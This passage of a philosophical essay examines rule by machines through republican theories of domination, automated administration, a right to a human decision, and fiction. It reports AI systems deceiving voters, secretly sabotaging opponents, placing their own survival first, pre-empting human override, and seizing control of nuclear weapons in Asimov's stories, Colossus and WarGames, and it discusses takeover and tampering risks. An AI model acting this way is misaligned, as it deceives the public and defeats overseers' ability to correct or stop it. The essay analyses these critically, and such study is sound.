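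Readers who commented on Forethought's website were more worried about who would control the machines. One argued that companies and states can rewrite an AI system's whole character, so whoever holds that power could capture every institution at once, or create millions of digital voters to support them. Adelstein replied that systems controlled by a corporation or state would presumably not be virtuous, and that if their owners did make them virtuous, it was not clear why their decisions would be bad. The reader answered that a company could build virtuous systems, wait until they were in power and then change them. This seems right, because a system's good character at the handover would not prevent later tampering. The essay proposes requiring rival companies' systems to agree before a plan goes ahead, with investigators checking for collusion. That would help, though the reader thought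 a few conspirators could still manipulate all the systems.

Another reader asked why a system aligned with human values would ever endorse a morality that conflicts with them. Adelstein could say that by alignment he means a lack of hidden aims, not agreement with everything people now believe. But if the machine recommended something that nearly everyone finds appalling, people might be unable to tell whether its moral judgement was better than theirs or its reasoning had gone wrong.

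Adelstein would like an early handoff of power to machines to be reversible through some legal process, such as a constitutional convention. To use it, people would have to judge that the machines were governing badly, and the machines would have to give way even if they disagreed. People would therefore keep a veto over machine rule as a whole, though not over each decision.

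## Whether rule by machine leaves people freer

Someone who doubts that machines judge better than officials may still have reason to prefer them for the sake of freedom. Suppose a disabled woman's weekly support depends on one official. He has always awarded her the right sum, but she laughs at his jokes and says nothing when he turns up an hour late, because he could cut her payments next month if she annoyed him. If a formula set her payments at the same sum, she would no longer have to please him. On this version of the substitution argument, officials' discretion is objectionable even when they use it well, because it puts one person under another's will.

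### Pettit on domination

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit calls this kind of subjection domination. He rejects the more familiar view that people are free as long as nobody interferes with them, because it would count a slave as free if he had a kind master who never stopped him from doing anything. Such a slave still acts only with his master's permission.

In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit gives three conditions for domination. One person dominates another to the extent that

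1. he is able to interfere with her,
2. he can do so arbitrarily, and
3. the interference would affect choices that she is in a position to make.

A master who never raises his whip still dominates his slaves, because the ability to interfere is enough. Interference is arbitrary when someone may interfere or not as he pleases, without having to respect the interests of the people affected, as they see them. (Pettit later preferred the word "uncontrolled".) A judge who sends a thief to prison interferes with him, but she doesn't dominate him if the law limits what she may do and he can effectively challenge her decision. The third condition allows domination to be partial. For example, an employer may have complete power over a worker's shifts but none over whom she marries.

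IEET's *Freedom*, an essay on Pettit's work, describes a wife who charms her husband so thoroughly that he never wants to interfere in her decisions. If freedom were only the absence of interference, her flattery would have made her free, which Pettit thinks absurd. He compares choices to doors, and *Digital Domination* (2025), which applies his ideas to AI, quotes his requirement that there be "no doorkeeper who can close a door" more or less with impunity. His informal "eyeball test" for freedom is whether people can look each other in the eye without fear or deference.

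Defenders of the familiar view, such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, reply that they can explain the slave's lack of freedom without Pettit's theory. Even a kind master's slave can't insult his master and expect to carry on as before, so the master's power closes off some of the slave's options. On their view, a machine makes people freer only if they can do more under it, so a strict machine might leave them less free than a lazy official would.

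### The police search

In *Rule by Automation*, Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram (2022) argue that people who accept Pettit's account should welcome automated administration. Philosophers in Pettit's tradition, who call themselves republicans, already value the rule of law because it stops officials from acting on their own will. But officials have to apply the laws, which leaves them some discretion.

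Pettit accepts such discretion under four conditions. People must be able to contest decisions and punish abuses. The officials must be trustworthy by local standards. Citizens must have equal influence over the laws that bind the officials, and those laws must rest on reasons that everyone can accept as relevant. If these conditions hold, Pettit says, it is just "tough luck" when you dislike a decision.

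Sparks and Jayaram disagree, using the police search as their example. American police may stop and search someone on "reasonable suspicion", a standard from the Supreme Court's 1968 decision in *Terry v. Ohio*. Even if the public adopted this standard fairly and for good reasons, and anyone could contest a search, the standard is so vague that courts would often defer to the officer. A man walking home with a rucksack would therefore still depend on whether a particular officer chose to search him. This would be true even if she were perfectly honest, just as a slave is still subject to the will of a perfectly kind master. Justice William Douglas, who dissented in *Terry*, warned that the police could pick up a person whenever they "do not like the cut of his jib".

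Pettit could answer that a society can't do without official discretion, because without effective policing citizens would dominate one another. Sparks and Jayaram reply that automation now offers an alternative. They use "rule by automation" to mean any system that replaces human discretion in administering, enforcing or judging the law, from a red-light camera to a bail algorithm. They think it reduces domination in three ways. The system is not an agent, so it has no will that anyone could be subject to. It follows rules, so people can predict its decisions if it is transparent enough. And it has no moods, so nobody needs to humour it. Aristotle's friends of law wanted reason without desire, and Sparks and Jayaram describe automation as a fuller realisation of that ideal.

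The example of police searches illustrates the problem of discretion better than it shows that machines would solve it. Legislators use vague phrases like "reasonable suspicion" because they can't list every suspicious circumstance in advance. A programmer could write a precise rule instead, such as searching anyone who carries a bag within 500 metres of a burglary in the twenty minutes after it. That would remove the discretion, but the rule would be as inflexible as the law that Plato's stranger complained about. Alternatively, a language model could weigh all the circumstances as the officer did, but it would have just as much room for interpretation, and its decisions would be about as hard to predict. If a precise rule can be written, the legislature could also give it to the officer. The machine would have the advantage of following the rule every time, but that is a smaller benefit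 than abolishing discretion.

Consistent enforcement may also mean much more enforcement. Suppose 1,000 people a month in a town meet the standard for a search, but the police have time to search only 50 of them. A machine that applied the standard to everyone would order all 1,000 searches. Nobody would depend on an officer's whim, but twenty times as many people would be searched. Pettit accepts that interference takes away some of people's options even when it dominates nobody, and Carter and Kramer would count this as a loss of freedom. Voters might well demand a narrower standard once it applied to all of them, which would be a real but indirect benefit of automation.

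If the aim is only to keep anyone's will out of the decision, a lottery would work as well as a machine. Border guards who search every twentieth traveller, for example, are not choosing people they dislike. A machine is better than a lottery only if it also picks the right people, so this argument for machines needs a claim about their accuracy, which it did not originally include.

### Whose will is in the program

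Officials who install a system can build their own priorities into it, so its decisions may indirectly be theirs. Sparks and Jayaram take this objection seriously and compare it with the old worry that legislators may use law as a tool of their own power.

Part of their reply is that even a rule written for selfish reasons is better than a selfish ruler. They quote another republican, Frank Lovett, who observes that people under public rules know where they stand, can plan their lives and needn't curry favour. If a stingy minister wrote the formula for disability payments, the woman who laughed at the official's jokes would get less money but would no longer need to flatter anyone.

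Many republicans want more than this, so Sparks and Jayaram set conditions. The people's representatives, or their delegates, must put the system in place. Citizens must be able to contest its decisions, and it must weigh only factors that everyone can accept. A bank's loan program would fail these conditions if customers had no say in who ran the bank, could not challenge a refusal, and had no reason to accept the factors behind it. When a public system meets the conditions, Sparks and Jayaram think it no longer transmits its makers' private will and could even be an ideal public servant, because it has no agenda of its own.

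But the benefits Lovett describes depend on the rules staying the same until somebody publicly changes them. A parliament usually debates a new statute before passing it, whereas a contractor can change a program overnight, perhaps for a single town or claimant. If a ministry can adjust the formula whenever it likes, claimants depend on its will again, and they can't tell what it is inclined to do. A republican should therefore also require the government to announce changes before they take effect and let outsiders check which version is running.

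A deeper difficulty is that a process probably can't both give people a serious way to challenge decisions and be entirely free of discretion. Sparks and Jayaram would allow appeals either to a person or to another automated system. They admit that a human appeal brings discretion back, and say this may be a reason to automate appeals too. But a second program that applies the same rule can only check whether the first one applied it correctly. Someone who thinks the rule is wrong for her case needs to appeal to somebody with the discretion to set it aside.

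### Domination without a dominator

Some republicans deny that domination requires a dominating agent. In *Does a Mugger Dominate?* (2020), Dorothea Gädeke considers an armed mugger in a park in a sexist society. He could overpower a man or a woman, so he seems to dominate both under Pettit's definition, which Gädeke thinks is too broad. If he attacked a man, the authorities would effectively punish the mugger, so his power over the man doesn't reflect a difference in standing. Women in that society already have a lower standing, whether or not he enters the park. Gädeke calls this systemic domination. If she is right, replacing an official with a machine that has no will does not by itself free the people under his authority.

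Sparks and Jayaram answer that automation would also help make people equal. They draw on the legal philosopher Paul Gowder, who thinks the rule of law promotes equality when officials apply the rules in good faith, explain them publicly and make no irrelevant distinctions between people. A machine may interpret a rule badly, but it can't act in bad faith because it has no private ends. Its designers can also restrict it to acceptable factors. The philosopher Niko Kolodny sees an advantage in inherited laws because nobody can be the social inferior of the dead, and Sparks and Jayaram say that nobody is the social inferior of a program either.

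This answers the arrogance of officials well, but inequality among citizens poorly. If the law ranks people by caste, a machine that applies it impartially will keep the castes in place, perhaps more thoroughly than before, since no official could choose not to enforce it. Designers can remove caste from the data, but a surname or an address may still reveal it. And unlike the dead, the people who write and update the program belong to the same society as everyone else and may rank high in it.

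### Sparrow's pets

Sparks and Jayaram write about systems without a will. In a footnote, they set aside highly advanced AI with something equivalent to a will because it is remote from their present concerns. Robert Sparrow (2023) considers such a machine in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, a "superintelligence" far more capable than people in nearly everything.

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said that if we were lucky such machines might "decide to keep us as pets". Many researchers who fear this future have tried to work out how to make the machines friendly. Sparrow argues that even if they succeed, we will still be pets, because we will be free only for as long as the machines allow, like a dog that has the run of its owner's house.

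Sparrow argues that a friendly machine would still be a dictator, even if it interfered only for our own good or only after asking what we wanted. On the republican view, he says, power is compatible with freedom only if it is "hostage to reason". The ruler must listen to people's reasons, and people must be able to stop the ruler if its reasons don't convince them. Citizens can overthrow a government as a last resort. But writers on superintelligence usually assume that a superintelligent machine could defeat any attempt to limit it, so we would have only its goodwill to rely on.

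Sparrow doesn't think a promise of permanent friendliness would help. The machine would have to be unable to turn against us, perhaps because its design prevented it from ever wanting to. He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, or that something so limited would count as a genuine agent. Locking in its motives would also lock in its idea of what is good for us, which might be mistaken. He allows that we might sometimes have reason to accept life as pets, but he thinks we should see it as a threat rather than a prize.

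### Luck's comparison with God

Morgan Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, points out that the same argument would give us a reason to hope that God does not exist. An all-powerful God could interfere in any of our choices. Nobody could overthrow God or look God in the eye as an equal, and God's goodness would protect our freedom no better than the machine's friendliness would. Luck also doubts that fixed motives rule out agency, since most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun and are still agents.

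Yet many people, including some who don't believe in God, would like there to be one. Luck suggests dropping the assumption that we ought to want as much freedom as possible. He imagines a future in which luxury has corrupted humanity, and people decide to wipe out every civilisation that might one day threaten their comfort. A machine that can't act against human interests lets them do it, while one that can stops them. Luck thinks the second machine's future is plainly better, even though that machine dominates humanity. He wants what he calls optimal freedom, which is as much freedom as we can have while something can still stop us for the right reasons. Similarly, the philosopher Anca Gheaus argues that children would lose adequate care and intimacy if nobody, including their parents, had any arbitrary power over them.

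Luck therefore doesn't dispute that the friendly machine would dominate us, only that this settles whether we should want it. His example succeeds to that extent, since few people would insist on a freedom to commit genocide. The University of Cambridge's *Living with artificial intelligence* makes a similar point, that losing the freedom to behave badly isn't always bad.

But the comparison with God doesn't help much in deciding whether to build such a machine. The God in Luck's argument is good by definition, whereas engineers would have to infer a machine's goodness from its behaviour and might not be able to correct a mistake. Parents are a poor model too, because children grow up, and until then a court can remove them from cruel parents. Luck himself isn't confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent to have this power. Koutsakis and Giannakaki (2024),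 in *There is no "AI" in "Freedom" or in "God"*, call his approach "highly problematic" if we understand how the machine works, and even more so if we don't.

### If the machine is an agent

Most of Sparks and Jayaram's defence fails if the machine counts as an agent. They held that a police officer dominates the people she might search, even if she is trustworthy, fair laws bind her and anyone may contest her decisions. By their own reasoning, a machine with its own aims and a vague standard to interpret would dominate people too, however gentle it was.

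They could still defend a machine agent tightly bound by published rules, since people could predict what it would do and would gain nothing by flattering it. But somebody would have to be able to hold it to those rules. Tony Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories like Pettit's assume that rulers and ruled have roughly similar minds. Legislators can supervise a central bank, for example, because they can see whether inflation is on target, question the bankers and replace them. If a machine were far more capable than its overseers, they might keep a legal power to overrule it without knowing when to use it or being able to make it obey. Republicans usually respond to domination by reforming the institution, but Rost points out that here the domination would come from the gap in ability itself.

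Rost's historical comparison is the Roman dictator, whom the Senate appointed in an emergency for at most six months. In 458 BC Cincinnatus dealt with a military crisis in sixteen days and then resigned. He could have tried to stay, but the people around him expected him to leave and could have punished him if he hadn't. Rost suggests that several machines might check one another in a similar way, though he thinks republicans would still need new theory about what control over a much more capable ruler could mean.

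Present systems are far from Sparrow's superintelligence, and pursuing a goal that somebody else has set doesn't amount to having a will in Pettit's sense. Still, Sparks and Jayaram's case may weaken gradually as machines improve, long before anyone agrees that they are agents. A program that excuses a driver who runs a red light while rushing a child to hospital does its job better than a camera that photographs every car, partly because the program has some discretion, which the camera lacks.

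### Someone to blame

Sparks and Jayaram also have doubts. They suspect that anyone who imagines being sentenced to prison by a machine will feel uneasy, even if the sentence is perfectly just, and they look for a reason for the unease.

The legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue that a human judge, unlike a machine, could have been the defendant, and that this possibility helps both judge and defendant to see the judgement as coming from a community of equals. Sparks and Jayaram are not convinced. They argue that if a country chose its lifelong rulers by lot in childhood, anyone could have been a ruler, but nobody would call the result democratic.

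Sparks and Jayaram put more weight on our ability to judge officials in return. A defendant can blame or resent a judge, and the judge may feel it. They compare this to marriage. A couple might share every decision equally and accept criticism politely, but something would be missing if neither could be hurt by the other's resentment. People can criticise a program, but it makes little sense to resent it. They can blame its designer, who may honestly reply that she never foresaw their case. Sparks and Jayaram are not sure how much this matters in politics, since "Society, after all, isn't like a marriage."

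A machine with a will might be a proper target for resentment, as they note. But it would also be able to dominate us, so giving it a will to answer this worry would bring back the problem that automation was supposed to solve.

### Bearing the moral weight

Christine Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), raises a different objection, which applies even when nobody deserves blame. Suppose a program denies a man an expensive cancer drug, and every specialist agrees that the denial was correct. Nobody has an error to answer for, so the usual problem of accountability doesn't arise, but Susienka thinks the man still has a grievance. Her objection covers decisions this serious in which someone already has a duty to the person affected, as a doctor has to a patient or a judge to a defendant.

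She argues that such people are entitled to "recognition respect", the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for the respect we owe others simply because they are moral agents. In these cases, this respect requires somebody to bear the moral weight of the decision. A doctor does this if she understands what the refusal means for this man's life, endorses it as her own judgement and faces the consequences, but not if she only reads out the program's answer.

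Susienka accepts that many AI systems are agents in a thin sense, because they pursue goals and respond to their surroundings. But she argues that they can't recognise a patient as a fellow being with a life to lose, because they have no self-consciousness and don't share human vulnerability. Even if a future machine could, she asks whether we should pass our duties to something that lacks the relationships people have with one another.

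Susienka thinks handing these decisions to machines also harms the people who used to make them. A judge who has to send people to prison herself has reason to keep asking whether the sentences are too harsh. Susienka quotes the legal scholar Norman Spaulding, who holds that in a free society every statement of what the law requires also raises the question of whether to follow it. Juries have sometimes acquitted people because they thought the law itself was unjust. Susienka fears that if citizens stop making such judgements, they will become worse at them and feel less responsible for their society.

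Her argument is weaker where she claims that we can learn nothing about an individual case from probability. Meehl's example of the two revolvers shows that we can learn a good deal. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) argues more carefully that a decision that could seriously harm someone should rest on deliberation that takes his unusual circumstances into account, though the decision needn't go in his favour. *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (2022) adds that officials who work from data also treat people as numbers. Fully automated decisions differ in that the system usually uses no further information about the person. But a program could ask the patient what is unusual about his case and adjust its answer. He would then get more individual attention than many officials give, though still nobody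 would bear the weight of the decision.

### A right to a human decision

Susienka concludes that people should have a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases. She leaves the exact list to public debate, but expects it to include decisions about liberty, health and close relationships. The philosopher John Tasioulas has defended a similar right. Susienka also counts the legal scholar Aziz Huq as an ally, but his 2020 article is mostly sceptical of such a right and suggests that a right to a well-calibrated machine decision might be better.

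European law already contains a limited rule against decisions made solely by machine. The European Union adopted a version in 1995, and its successor is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which some lawyers call the Kafka provision. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) divides Article 22 into four conditions: there must be a decision, it must rest on automated processing of data, it must rest on that processing alone, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. The rule has exceptions, for example when the person has explicitly consented, and in some of these cases he can ask a human to reconsider the decision.

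The rule treats "solely" and "automated processing" as separate conditions, and "solely" has caused the most trouble. An agency might try to escape the rule by having a clerk approve whatever the program recommends. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made this harder when it ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. *Artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy, and the rule of law* (2021) proposes going further. People could demand that a person review an AI system's decision, and could usually choose to deal with a human instead of a robot. States would also reserve some tasks for humans where a machine might violate someone's dignity.

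A right to have a person review a decision still leaves the original decision to the machine. If a program refuses the cancer drug and a doctor looks at the case only when the patient complains, nobody has borne the weight of the original refusal. Susienka also doubts that reviewers would often overrule the machine. She cites the legal scholar Karen Yeung, who warns that reviewers can become "moral crumple zones" who take the blame for a system they only partly control.

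But human officials often fail to give this recognition. The Israeli parole judges gave each prisoner only a few minutes, and a tired judge can sentence a man without looking up from the file. Susienka could reply that such a judge at least has a duty to the defendant and wrongs him by ignoring it, whereas a machine has no such duty. That is probably true, but it is little comfort to the defendant. A right to a human decision only makes recognition possible. To make it likely, the law would also have to give the official enough time and the power to decide otherwise, and require her to hear the defendant and give the decision in her own name.

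Automation might help to free the time for this. If ten officials have 400 working hours a week between them for 2,400 claims, they can give each claim ten minutes. If a program approved the 1,800 clearest claims, they could give each of the other 600 forty minutes. Few people whose claims are approved will mind that no official considered them. Officials would still make every refusal themselves, and Susienka's argument applies most strongly to refusals.

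The choice is harder if the machine also makes fewer mistakes. Suppose doctors wrongly refuse treatment to 30 patients in every 1,000 and a program wrongly refuses 10. If all 1,000 had a right to a doctor's decision, 20 more of them would wrongly be refused treatment. Susienka accepts that a machine may sometimes be the best option overall, and asks only that we recognise what we lose by using it. For those 20 patients, at least, getting treatment would seem worth the loss of a human decision.

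Some people may not want the recognition. The woman who laughed at the official's jokes has had enough of his personal attention and might prefer a formula. Susienka mentions people whom biased officials have repeatedly mistreated, and says we need not prevent anyone who wants an AI judge from having one. The right would then resemble the American right to a jury trial, which a defendant can usually give up.

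But her argument doesn't leave the choice to the defendant alone. She notes that judges have duties to victims too, and a victim may want a human to decide even if the defendant doesn't. The public also has an interest in having citizens who still take responsibility for punishment, and a defendant can't give that up on its behalf. The choice also has to be a real one. If a human hearing takes eighteen months and a machine could rule the next day, a man waiting in jail will choose the machine whatever he thinks about dignity.

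Defendants would also choose tactically. If sympathy sways only human judges, as in Posner and Saran's war crimes experiment, a defendant with a moving story would ask for a human judge, and one people tend to dislike would ask for the machine. The choice would protect the disliked defendant from a judge's hostility, but the one with the moving story would still benefit from a judge's sympathy.

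## Machine rulers in fiction

No country has handed its whole government to a machine, but novelists and film-makers have been imagining it since the 1940s. Their stories help to examine two assumptions the substitution argument usually makes: that the machine will pursue the right aims, and that people can take the power back if it doesn't. A defendant who regrets choosing a machine judge can ask for a human at his next trial, but a country might never be able to reverse its choice.

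To take power back from a machine, people have to find out that it is governing badly, be able to stop it, and then do its work themselves. If they can't do all three, the transfer of power is permanent, even if the law allows people to reverse it.

### A robot for mayor

In Isaac Asimov's story "Evidence" (1946, reprinted in *I, Robot*, 1950), the lawyer Stephen Byerley runs for mayor of an American city. A political boss accuses him of being a robot, which would bar him from office. Asimov's robots have three laws built into their brains. A robot may not injure a human being, or let one come to harm by doing nothing. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law. It must protect itself unless this conflicts with either of the others. Because of the first law, Byerley can prove that he is human by hitting somebody. When a heckler at a rally dares him to, he does, and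 he wins the election.

Susan Calvin, an expert on robot psychology, is sorry to lose the robot. She tells Byerley that a robot would make the best possible head of a government, because the laws would make it "incapable of tyranny, of corruption, of stupidity, of prejudice". But the laws wouldn't prevent stupidity, since a rule against harming people doesn't make a robot intelligent. Byerley objects that a robot's brain is simpler than a human one. Calvin answers that the robot would have advisers, but human advisers could bring back the prejudice and corruption she wants to eliminate.

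Calvin also expects the robot to leave office after "a decent term", even though it could live for ever, because people would be hurt to learn that a robot had ruled them. The robot alone would decide when to go, because the voters can't take back power they don't know they have given to a robot.

She then hints that the heckler was a second robot, which would mean that Byerley broke no law by hitting him. If she is right, the election was a fraud. Byerley admits that his own side spread the rumour that he could not hit a man, to provoke the challenge. The first law apparently allows a robot to deceive an entire electorate for the voters' own good. Byerley later becomes the first World Co-ordinator, and he arranges for his body to be destroyed when he dies so that nobody can prove what he was.

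Calvin says Stephen Byerley was a very good mayor, and Asimov gives us no reason to doubt it. But Asimov leaves out the awkward decisions a mayor has to make, such as where to build a new fire station when the city can afford only one. Some district will be less safe wherever the mayor puts it, and a law against harming people doesn't determine which district to choose.

### The Machines

In Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), the machine rulers consider humanity as a whole. In 2052, four giant computers called the Machines direct the economies of Earth's four regions. Byerley, who is finishing his second term as World Co-ordinator, says that people have fought over dynasties, religions, colonies and economic systems, and that force never settled these conflicts. The Machines have removed the reasons for war by ending unemployment and shortages. Officially they only advise, since they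 cannot enforce their recommendations.

Then small things go wrong. A steel company produces 20,000 tons too much, and a canal in Mexico falls two months behind. Byerley suspects that the Society for Humanity, a group of powerful people who dislike the Machines, is ignoring the Machines' instructions in order to discredit them. He wants to outlaw the Society and make every executive swear that he doesn't belong to it. Calvin believes Byerley is a robot and had said that a robot would be incapable of tyranny, but she objects to his plan only on the grounds that it will fail.

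In Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict", Susan Calvin thinks that nobody can effectively disobey the Machines, because they allow for disobedience in their calculations. Suppose a manager always makes 10% less steel than the Machine tells him to. If 900 tons are needed, the Machine orders 1,000, and he produces the right amount. Human override then fails as a safeguard, because the Machine has already corrected for it. This works only when disobedience is predictable, so a manager who decided by tossing a coin would be harder to correct for.

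Calvin concludes that the Machines caused the errors on purpose, to move their opponents out of positions where they could do damage. One member of the Society has lost his factory and another his post as an engineer, but neither is badly hurt. On her reading, the Machines work for all humanity rather than for any one person, so the first law now forbids them to harm humanity or let it come to harm. Losing the Machines would harm humanity more than anything else, so they protect themselves first. Nobody has rewritten the laws, but a robot's own survival, which originally came last, now comes first, and individuals lose their protection whenever the Machines think humanity will gain.

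Anyone would find it very hard to tell if this had gone wrong. The engineers can't check the Machines, which came from ten rounds of design in which each brain helped to calculate a more complicated one. When Byerley asks a Machine about the steel, it answers, "The matter admits of no explanation." The head of the Eastern Region tells Byerley that waste is just under a tenth of one percent of turnover, and Byerley points out that it was nearer a thousandth of one percent in the Machine's first years. The regional head attributes this rise of almost a hundredfold to the growth of the yeast industry, which is twenty times its former size. Failing Machines, disobedient managers or a secret plan for our benefit could also explain the figure.

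Calvin admits that her theory is a guess. It is a poor reason to trust the Machines because any apparent mistake may be a hidden kindness, so no result can count against them.

The regional heads also differ on whether people could manage without the Machines. The Eastern one calls his post a sinecure because the Machine does all the work. His colleague in the Tropics insists that his people could manage without their Machine, though more slowly, but Asimov never tests this.

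Byerley is horrified that humanity has lost its say in its future. Calvin replies that it never had one, because climate, war and economic forces that nobody understood had always determined that future. She has a point, but people can argue about a recession and vote out the government that handled it badly, which they can't do with a plan that its makers keep secret from them.

### One voter for the whole country

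Asimov's "Franchise" (1955) is about the failings of elections. An old man remembers people promising that a computer called Multivac would end party politics and the waste of money on campaigns once it took over the voting. In 2008 Multivac selects Norman Muller of Bloomington, Indiana, as the only voter in the presidential election. Muller answers a series of questions, and Multivac combines his answers with all its other data to work out whom the country would have elected. The law requires Muller to take part, and nobody asks him to choose a candidate, but he goes home proud that Americans have once again exercised their "free, untrammeled franchise".

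Isaac Asimov published "Franchise" in 1955, three years after UNIVAC I, an early computer, correctly forecast Eisenhower's landslide on election night. In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, Revel and Pénigaud (2025) read the story as an expression of the old wish to know perfectly what a society wants. They think nobody can know this, because a people has no single will independent of the procedure used to find it. Polls, ballots and computer summaries all produce representations of a people's will, some more reasonable than others. Revel and Pénigaud would let AI systems help people discover what they have in common, but warn against treating the result as a binding decision.

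If a count of ballots is only one more representation, it isn't obvious why it should be binding. Part of the answer is that casting a ballot also helps put someone in office. An estate agent who correctly predicts the price at which a woman would sell her house hasn't bought it. Similarly, a perfect election forecast doesn't put anybody in office until people agree to treat it as an election, and Muller's neighbours can no longer refuse to do so.

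Multivac looks like the easiest of these machines to replace, since the country only has to print ballot papers again, but it would be harder to notice the need. People could check UNIVAC's forecast against the real count the next morning, but under Multivac there is no count. If its model of the voters had been growing less accurate for twenty years, the winners would look just as legitimate. Holding an ordinary election in a few randomly chosen states each time would be a cheap way to check, though it would bring back some of the campaigning.

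### Protection from harm

Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" appeared in *Astounding Science Fiction* in July 1947. Its robots, the humanoids, exist "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm." Their inventor, Sledge, had discovered a new physical force that led to a war and destroyed his planet. He concluded that people would misuse any tool, so he made sure that nobody could ever use the humanoids for their own purposes.

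People in the story give up control to the humanoids gradually. Underhill, who sells older and clumsier robots in a small town, finds the humanoids' new showroom on his way home, and they offer him a free trial. Humanoids soon replace the town's police officers and bank tellers, and then put Underhill out of business. A sensible person might accept any one of these services. But the humanoids' motto sets no limit on what counts as harm, and most things people do carry some risk. Kirkus Reviews' *The Humanoids*, a review of the story and the novel that followed it, describes the result as a ban on anything dangerous, exciting or new. Early in the story, Underhill enjoys mending a screen door with a hammer and nails. By the end, he sits with his hands folded because there is nothing left for him to do.

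Sledge and Underhill try to destroy the humanoids' home planet with a beam, and fail. The humanoids operate on Sledge's brain, and he comes back with no memory of his past and says he is happy. A humanoid in the showroom had earlier told Underhill that the humanoids had eliminated unhappiness on many other planets, which was probably true by their own measure. A ruler that can alter people's minds can make them content however it governs, so their contentment is no evidence of how well it governs.

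Sledge's precaution seriously attempts to address Wiener's worry that people would use governing machines to control everyone else. It kept every would-be tyrant from taking control of the machines, but it also kept Sledge from doing so when he realised his mistake. Real designers have the same problem. They can require several people to approve a change, or impose a delay before it takes effect, but then the system's safety depends on those people.

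Williamson said in a 1991 interview that he wrote the story in the shadow of the atomic bomb. He came to think its emotional force derived from his childhood on an isolated ranch, where people he loved had protected him too much. Stoddard, in *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of "benevolence"*, uses the story to illustrate how science fiction writers comment on one another's earlier stories. According to Troynovant's *Perfect Servants*, Asimov's three laws and Williamson's motto are basically the same rules but lead to opposite results.

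Much of the difference comes from what counts as harm. Calvin thinks hurt pride is a harm, so on her theory the Machines conceal what they are doing. The humanoids treat frustration as a condition to cure by surgery. Both follow their instruction to prevent harm, which suggests that such an instruction leaves most of the important choices open.

### Taking people out of the chain of command

In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), the President wants to remove emotion and error from the control of nuclear weapons. He gives a computer irreversible command of his country's arsenal and is relieved to be rid of the burden. Charles Forbin, who led the project to build the computer, has doubts.

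Making the transfer irreversible is less stupid than it sounds. If the President could overrule the computer, an enemy might gamble that he would lose his nerve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker gains 10 if nobody retaliates and loses 100 if somebody does. If the chance of retaliation is p, he can expect

10(1 − p) − 100p

which is negative once p is above 1/11, or about 9%. A President who would retaliate one time in ten is therefore enough to deter him. If the prize were worth 100, deterring him would take a chance of more than one in two. Certainty does add something, especially against an enemy who misjudges the odds, but it has to be worth more than the ability to stop the machine.

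In the novel, Colossus discovers a Soviet counterpart, Guardian, and the two computers demand a link. When the alarmed governments cut it, each computer fires a missile at the other's country and refuses to intercept the incoming one until the link is restored. The governments give in, but thousands die anyway. Colossus's fortress in the Rocky Mountains, built to keep enemies out, also keeps out its owners. Forbin's side later tries to disable the warheads secretly during maintenance, but Colossus notices, detonates one in its silo and has a missile fired at Los Angeles.

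Colossus does prevent war between states, as its builders told it to, but they had assumed without saying so that it would keep taking orders. It tells Forbin that people will come to respect and even love it. He answers "Never!", but the novel ends with the same word and a question mark.

*WarGames* (1983), directed by John Badham, starts with a more modest transfer. Two air force officers in an underground launch centre receive an order, with correct codes, to fire their missiles, which requires both of them to turn a key. The senior officer wants to speak to someone by telephone before he kills twenty million people, but he can't get through. He refuses to turn his key, even when his colleague points a gun at him. The order was a drill, and 22% of crews failed to launch in such drills. An engineer named McKittrick persuades the government to replace the crews with a computer called WOPR,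 which continually simulates wars. The President would still give the order to launch, and the computer would only carry it out.

A drill of this kind counts every order as genuine, so the only mistake it can detect is a refusal to launch. If 100 crews received a launch order by mistake, the 22 that refused would be right and the other 78 would start a nuclear war. McKittrick's figure doesn't measure how often an order might be a mistake, which he needed to know before he removed the people who might question it. But the figure also shows that those officers gave little protection against a false order.

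The false alarm comes later in the plot, when a teenager looking for new computer games dials into WOPR and starts one called Global Thermonuclear War. The screens at the military's command centre fill with Soviet missiles that don't exist. The general in charge is about to strike back when WOPR's inventor persuades him to wait. The moment of impact passes, and the bases that should have been destroyed answer his calls. The general avoids a mistaken counterattack because the inventor doubts the screens and there is time to check by telephone, as the officer in the first scene had asked to do.

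WOPR then tries to finish its game by finding the real launch codes. Nobody dares to unplug it, because the missile silos would treat the loss of contact as a sign that the command centre had been destroyed, and would launch automatically. If the silos still had crews, the general could ring them and tell them not to turn their keys. The teenager gets WOPR to play noughts and crosses against itself until it learns that some games have no winner. It then simulates every nuclear war, finds no winner there either, and stops. Real planners should not rely on a machine learning this lesson.

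### The Culture

The most attractive machine government in fiction is probably the one in the Culture novels, which the Scottish writer Iain M. Banks published between 1987 and 2012. Machines called Minds run the ships and artificial worlds of the Culture, a civilisation spread across the galaxy. People have left nearly all administration to them, mainly because human brains are far too slow for it. There is no money and hardly any law, and people live for centuries and do more or less as they please. In a 1994 essay, Banks described the Culture's politics as a series of referendums that anyone may call, in which people and intelligent machines each have one vote.

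People who dislike this can leave the Culture, and a large faction does so rather than take part in a war. Underhill had no such choice, because the humanoids were spreading to every inhabited planet. But if the people of the Culture voted to dismiss the Minds, the Minds would have to be willing to go, since no human force could make them. Their freedom depends on the machines' goodwill, which is Sparrow's objection to even the friendliest machine ruler. The main character of Banks's first Culture novel, *Consider Phlebas*, makes a cruder form of this complaint. He fights for the Culture's enemies because he thinks its machines have replaced its people.

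The Minds are fallible too. In *Excession* (1996), some of them conspire to provoke a war with a cruel neighbouring species. In *Look to Windward* (2000), the Culture's attempt to reform another society's caste system sets off a civil war that kills billions of people, who had no vote in the Culture's referendums.

Much of the Culture's good government also depends on its wealth. The Minds never have to divide a fixed budget between hospitals and prisons, because there is always enough of everything. A present-day finance ministry with a brilliant machine would still have limited tax revenue and would have to disappoint some people. The novels offer very little guidance on how it should choose them.

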